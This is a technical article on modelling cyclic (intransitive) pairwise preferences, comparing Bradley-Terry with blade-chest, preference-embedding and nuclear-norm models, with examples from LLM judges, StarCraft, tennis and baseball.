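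With one of the prompts that Liu and colleagues tested, the judge Qwen3-32B picked the wrong response in 14% of its untied comparisons and had a cycle rate of 6.7%. If 14% of all comparisons were independent random errors, about a third of the prompts would contain a cycle, ignoring ties. Most of the judge's errors must therefore be systematic, such as a consistent preference for longer answers, and these largely fit into a ranking. The few cycles could come from a small amount of noise, from a few prompts with real cycles, or from both.

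A low cycle rate is not necessarily a good sign either, because ties cannot form cycles:

| Instructions to the judge | Accuracy on untied comparisons | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% |

The most accurate instructions produced the most cycles. Liu and colleagues explain that decisive instructions lead judges to pick a winner more often, both rightly and wrongly, while cautious ones lead to more ties. We should therefore compare cycle rates only between judges that declare ties about equally often.

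Liu and colleagues also cite training results as evidence for the noise explanation. A language model trained on judgements with the cycles removed scored 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 51.6 when they left the cycles in and 51.0 when they reversed the conflicting judgements. The scores varied by about one point between repeated runs, so these differences are too small to settle where the cycles came from.

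Repeated judgements of the same triples would be much better evidence. Under the Bradley-Terry model, noise should produce about as many cycles in one direction as in the other, whereas a real cycle favours one direction. In the running example, 100 sets of three choices would contain about 38 cycles in the direction of the majorities and one in the other. Testing whether the two counts are consistent with a fair coin is enough, and requires no fitted scores.

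The repeats have to vary for this to work. A language model that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat its first cycle every time, whatever caused it. Changing the order of the two responses and the wording of the instructions helps show whether the cycle depends on the responses or on how they were presented.

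## Comparing the fit with models that allow cycles

Besides running a formal test, we can check for misfit by comparing predictions. We hold out some of the choices, fit a Bradley-Terry model and a model that allows cycles to the rest, and see which predicts the held-out choices better. If the preferences have a large cyclic component, the model that allows cycles should predict better. If the apparent cycles are mostly noise, it will do no better or slightly worse, because it has fitted patterns that don't recur.

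### Log odds from vectors

We can put the log odds of i beating j in entry m_ij of a table M, so that p_ij = σ(m_ij). The table is skew-symmetric, meaning that m_ji = −m_ij. Any comparison probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 give such a table, but the Bradley-Terry model allows only those of the form m_ij = s_i − s_j.

The simplest extension gives each item two numbers, x and y, and sets

m_ij = x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

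If we draw each item as an arrow from the origin to the point (x, y), then m_ij is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from i to j. So an item beats every item whose arrow is less than 180 degrees counterclockwise from its own.

For rock-paper-scissors, we draw three arrows of equal length r, 120 degrees apart, in the counterclockwise order rock, scissors, paper. Each item then beats the next, and paper beats rock because the order wraps around. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, so the log odds that an item beats the next are 0.866r². When r is 1.59, the log odds are about 2.2, which corresponds to a win rate of 90%.

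The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which item i has the numbers (s_i, 1), since then m_ij = s_i × 1 − 1 × s_j = s_i − s_j. All the arrows end on a horizontal line above the origin, so they point into the same half of the plane. A majority cycle can occur only if the arrows go all the way round the origin, so the Bradley-Terry model cannot produce one.

*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives a formula for calculating an item's two numbers from its log odds against two reference items. A Bradley-Terry score needs only one reference item. For the running example, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, the formula gives (0, 1) for A, (−2.20, 0) for B and (0.41, −0.39) for C. These reproduce all three win rates.

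With two numbers per item, the model can match any three log odds, but not always more. If a fourth item D beats A and B 80% of the time each, the model predicts that D loses to C 69% of the time, whatever the true rate is. It can't represent an item that beats every member of a cycle, because an item only beats items whose arrows lie in one half of the plane, and the cycle's three arrows surround the origin. This explains why the two-dimensional model never learned the cycle in Huang and colleagues' experiment with a dominant fourth response.

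A model can avoid this limit by giving each item several pairs of numbers and adding up the resulting log odds. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, such a model can reproduce any skew-symmetric table.

### Blade-chest models and preference embeddings

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced the blade-chest model in 2016 for games and sports. Each player has a blade vector b for attack, a chest vector c for vulnerability, and an ordinary score. In the version based on inner products,

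m_ij = b_i · c_j − b_j · c_i + s_i − s_j.

With one-dimensional vectors and no scores, this is the two-number model. The scores let it represent the example with D, since D can have a high score and zero vectors. If all the vectors are zero, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. Duan, Li and colleagues extend the idea in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2017) by also learning from the data how the coordinates interact.

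Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model (GPM), which predicted cyclic labels perfectly in the experiment described earlier, uses the same construction for language model responses. A network takes a prompt and a response and outputs a vector for the response, called a preference embedding. It also uses the prompt to set the weight of each pair of coordinates, so a trade-off can matter for one prompt and not for another.

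A model that reads two responses together can also represent cycles, but it has to process every pair. For 100 responses, that means 4,950 pairs, whereas the GPM processes each of the 100 responses once. The pairwise model's prediction may also change with the order of the responses, whereas swapping two vectors in the GPM always flips the sign of the log odds.

### Why these models are harder to fit

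The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave, so a fitting procedure can't get stuck at a local peak below the highest one. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that a model that allows cycles can't have a concave log-likelihood if it computes each probability from parameters of the two items. If the probability that i beats j is p_ij = f(λ_i, λ_j), where λ_i contains all the parameters for item i, and ln f is concave, then no choice of parameters produces a majority cycle.

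If ln f is concave, the model cannot produce a three-item cycle. To see why, suppose f(λ_A, λ_B), f(λ_B, λ_C) and f(λ_C, λ_A) are all above 1/2. Each item appears once in each position, so the average parameter in both positions is λ̄ = (λ_A + λ_B + λ_C)/3. By concavity, f(λ̄, λ̄) is at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, which is above 1/2. But two items with identical parameters must each win half the time, so f(λ̄, λ̄) = 1/2, a contradiction.

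Rotating all three rock-paper-scissors arrows by 180 degrees leaves every log odds unchanged, so the original and rotated arrows fit equally well. Halfway between these two positions, every arrow has length zero and every prediction is 50%. For the 90% cycle, the loss is 0.325 at either position and 0.693 at the midpoint.

Losing a concave likelihood may not be a serious obstacle in practice. Makhijani and Ugander fitted three such models to nine datasets, repeating each fit five times, and found that the local peaks for a given model had almost the same likelihood. The loss matters even less for neural-network reward models, whose likelihood is not concave in the weights even with the Bradley-Terry loss.

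### A concave likelihood with cycles

In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) fit a model that allows cycles by solving a convex problem, which has no inferior local peaks. They estimate the entries of the table M directly, with one parameter for each pair, instead of giving parameters to items.

This is consistent with the theorem. The proof can average three comparisons because the same function f gives all three probabilities from the items' parameters. In Lee and Chen's model, p_AB, p_BC and p_CA each have their own parameter, so the argument does not apply. Each pair's log-likelihood is concave in its own m_ij, so the sum over all pairs is concave whether or not the entries form a cycle. Makhijani and Ugander claim in their abstract that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can exhibit intransitive preferences. This claim is too broad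 because the theorem covers only models with item-level parameters.

With a free parameter for every pair, the fit would copy the observed win rates and could not predict results for pairs that have never met. Lee and Chen therefore limit the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Any skew-symmetric table is a sum of patterns like the two-number model, each with its own strength, and the nuclear norm is twice the total strength. The limit favours a few patterns that many pairs share, and these patterns also determine the predictions for unseen pairs. The limit keeps the problem convex because the average of two tables within it is also within it. The problem would not be convex if each item were limited to exactly two numbers, because the average of two such tables can need four numbers per item.

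This approach works for a fixed list of players but doesn't extend directly to reward models. With 1,958 players, the table has about 1.9 million free entries, and the model cannot compute an entry for a new item from its features. Lee and Chen leave the use of item features to future work.

### StarCraft and tennis

Lee and Chen compared their model with Bradley-Terry on professional matches of the strategy game StarCraft II and on men's professional tennis. They held out 30% of the matches for testing and used another 20% to choose the nuclear-norm limit.

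| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs of players who met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy of Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of Lee and Chen's model | 76.6% | 65.2% |

The held-out log-likelihoods favour the same model in each game, but their totals look too large for the number of matches, so accuracy is the safer measure.

Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players can choose units that counter an opponent's, while top tennis players can't have an obvious weakness. Changes in skill over time could also explain part of the StarCraft gain. The matches span several years, and neither model uses their dates. If A beat B early on, B beat C later and C beat A at the end, the results could look like a cycle simply because the players improved or declined.

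Fitting noise as cycles may not be the only cause of the small loss in tennis, because the nuclear-norm limit restricts ordinary score differences as well as cycles. Even if the tennis model used the entire limit for scores, their standard deviation could be at most 0.22, or about 37 Elo points. The Bradley-Terry fit has no such limit.

Lee and Chen also report that 70% of the 1.25 billion triples of StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity in the fitted model. Their definition corresponds to the strong condition, which a triple can violate without forming a majority cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Among this many players, at most about a quarter of triples can form majority cycles. If the log odds were independent random numbers, with either sign equally likely, 75% of triples would violate the strong condition.

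The 70% figure is also mostly extrapolation. About 98% of the pairs never met in the training data, so nearly every triple includes at least one probability that the model inferred from other matches. The improvement in held-out accuracy is better evidence that a single score per player is not enough.

### Nine baseball seasons

Spearing and colleagues tested a different model on American League baseball from 2010 to 2018. It adds a term for each pair to the score difference:

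m_ij = s_i − s_j + θ_ij.

The model sorts the pairs into a few groups and uses one θ for each group instead of a separate θ for every pair. One group has a θ of zero. The model also sorts the teams into groups whose members have equal scores, and it estimates the number of groups from the data. Bradley-Terry is the special case with no pair-specific terms.

They compared this model with three others. One was Makhijani and Ugander's majority vote model, which gives each team three skills, adds noise to them, and awards the game to the team that does better on at least two. For each season, they trained every model on a random 70% of the games, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows their results averaged over the nine seasons.

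| Model | Reduction in loss per game, compared with a coin toss |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.017 |
| Blade-chest | 0.021 |
| Majority vote | 0.022 |
| Grouped scores and pair terms | 0.047 |

The grouped model came first in every season, and its improvement over a coin toss was 2.8 times that of Bradley-Terry. But we can't attribute the whole gain to cycles, because the model also groups the scores, which reduces noise when teams are closely matched. The comparison did not include a Bradley-Terry model with grouped scores, which would have separated the two effects. The other two models that allow cycles gained much less. In four seasons, the 95% interval for the blade-chest model extended below zero, so on some splits it predicted worse than a coin toss.

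Noise can look like a pair-specific advantage. In 2018, Baltimore won 11 of 19 games against Tampa Bay, a much stronger team overall, and the model estimated a large pair-specific advantage for Baltimore. But a win rate over 19 games has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and some of the league's 105 pairs will have surprising records by chance. None of the four models included home advantage, which can also be mistaken for a pair-specific effect if one team hosts more of the games.

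The choice of held-out games affects what the comparison tests. Holding out random games tests whether an advantage seen in some games between two teams recurs in their other games. Holding out all the games between certain pairs tests whether the model can predict new matchups. Vector models can produce predictions for these pairs, but the grouped model cannot estimate a θ for two teams with no games against each other in the training data.

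### The cost of extra parameters

A more flexible model has more numbers to estimate, and the errors in those estimates make its predictions worse. As a standard approximation, each freely estimated number adds 1/(2N) to the expected loss on a new choice, where N is the number of choices in the training data. Suppose we have ten items and 20 choices per pair, so N = 900:

| Model | Free numbers | Added loss from estimation |
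|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 9 | 0.005 |
| Two numbers per item | 17 | 0.009 |
| One number per pair | 45 | 0.025 |

The two-number model has 17 free numbers instead of 20 because we can change three of them without affecting any log odds. The model with one number per pair predicts better than Bradley-Terry only if Bradley-Terry's misfit exceeds 0.020 per choice, which is about the misfit from a balanced 60% cycle. For the two-number model, the threshold is only about 0.004, provided it can represent the cyclic component.

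A model can therefore fail a formal test and still predict better than a more flexible one. In Xing's analysis of 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes, the deviance of 70.6 was large enough to reject Bradley-Terry. But a model with one number per pair would have 43 more parameters than Bradley-Terry. Its expected gain on new votes is (70.6 − 2 × 43)/(2 × 15,001), or about −0.0005 per vote, so it would probably have predicted slightly worse.

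Liu and colleagues used simulations to show how noisy small samples are. They generated log odds for 14 items from the two-number model, sampled choices, and fitted the best two-number approximation to the observed log odds. With four choices per pair, the approximation captured only 48% of the squared log odds, so more than half of the apparent structure was sampling error. With 64 choices per pair, it captured 88%.

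Another analysis covered 3,600 sets of judgements by language models, each comparing seven similar systems on five questions. About 35% of the sets contained a majority cycle. The two-number approximation removed the cycles from 92% of these, even though it can represent cycles. Many of the cycles were probably due to chance, given how few questions each set contained. But the approximation may have removed some real ones, because the same two numbers also had to describe which systems were better overall.

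Lee and Chen derive a related disadvantage for large tables. If the nuclear-norm limit relative to the table's size and the share of compared pairs both stay fixed, the average squared error in the probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items, and no method can improve on this rate in general. Quadrupling the number of items therefore halves the error, whereas under strong stochastic transitivity it can cut the error to roughly a quarter.

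Okahara and colleagues reduce the risk of fitting noise with a Bayesian model whose prior shrinks the cyclic component towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This prior does not directly shrink the scores. When there is little evidence of cycles, the fit stays close to Bradley-Terry.

A model can be wrong about pairs that rarely play each other with little effect on its overall accuracy. Duan and colleagues give an example with eight pairs of players, where six pairs played 15 games each and two pairs played only three each. A model that predicts the wrong winner for both rare pairs has an accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 66.7% for a model that gets every pair right. Reporting results separately for each pair would reveal the errors, although three games are too few to establish which player is better.

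### Getting a ranking

A model with cycles does not produce a ranking by itself, so developers who need one have to add a rule. Spearing and colleagues rank teams by their average predicted win probability against all the others. In 2018 this rule moved Tampa Bay from sixth to fifth, because the average gave less weight to Tampa Bay's frequent games against Baltimore.

Another rule multiplies the probabilities that each item beats those below it and picks the ranking with the highest product. Finding that ranking is computationally hard in general, but Liu and colleagues prove that there is a shortcut for the two-number model. We add an arrow that makes all the arrows sum to zero, then list the items counterclockwise from it. In the running example, this gives the ranking A, B, C, which reverses one majority, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit with equal counts reverses two.

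### When the plain model is the better choice

The Bradley-Terry model is usually the better starting point when there are few choices per pair, because it has the fewest parameters to estimate. It is also enough for comparing items by their average performance in a round robin.

Strong cycles may be uncommon in many applications. Makhijani and Ugander counted majority cycles in the observed win rates of several datasets. They found 90 among the 161,700 triples of 100 rated jokes, and none in three of seven elections. Cycles were more common in the fighting game Street Fighter, where they made up 476 of the 6,545 triples of characters, or about 7%. Some of these cycles will be due to chance.

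The extra parameters are easier to justify when individual matchups matter and we have many recorded choices for each pair, or when many pairs share the same pattern. A sensible comparison includes a model that reduces to Bradley-Terry when its cyclic part is zero, and treats the scores the same way in both models. Any improvement on held-out choices then comes from the additional terms, though these can also correct for a logistic curve of the wrong shape. To attribute the improvement to majority cycles, we would still need to find specific cyclic triples whose three majorities recur in the held-out data.
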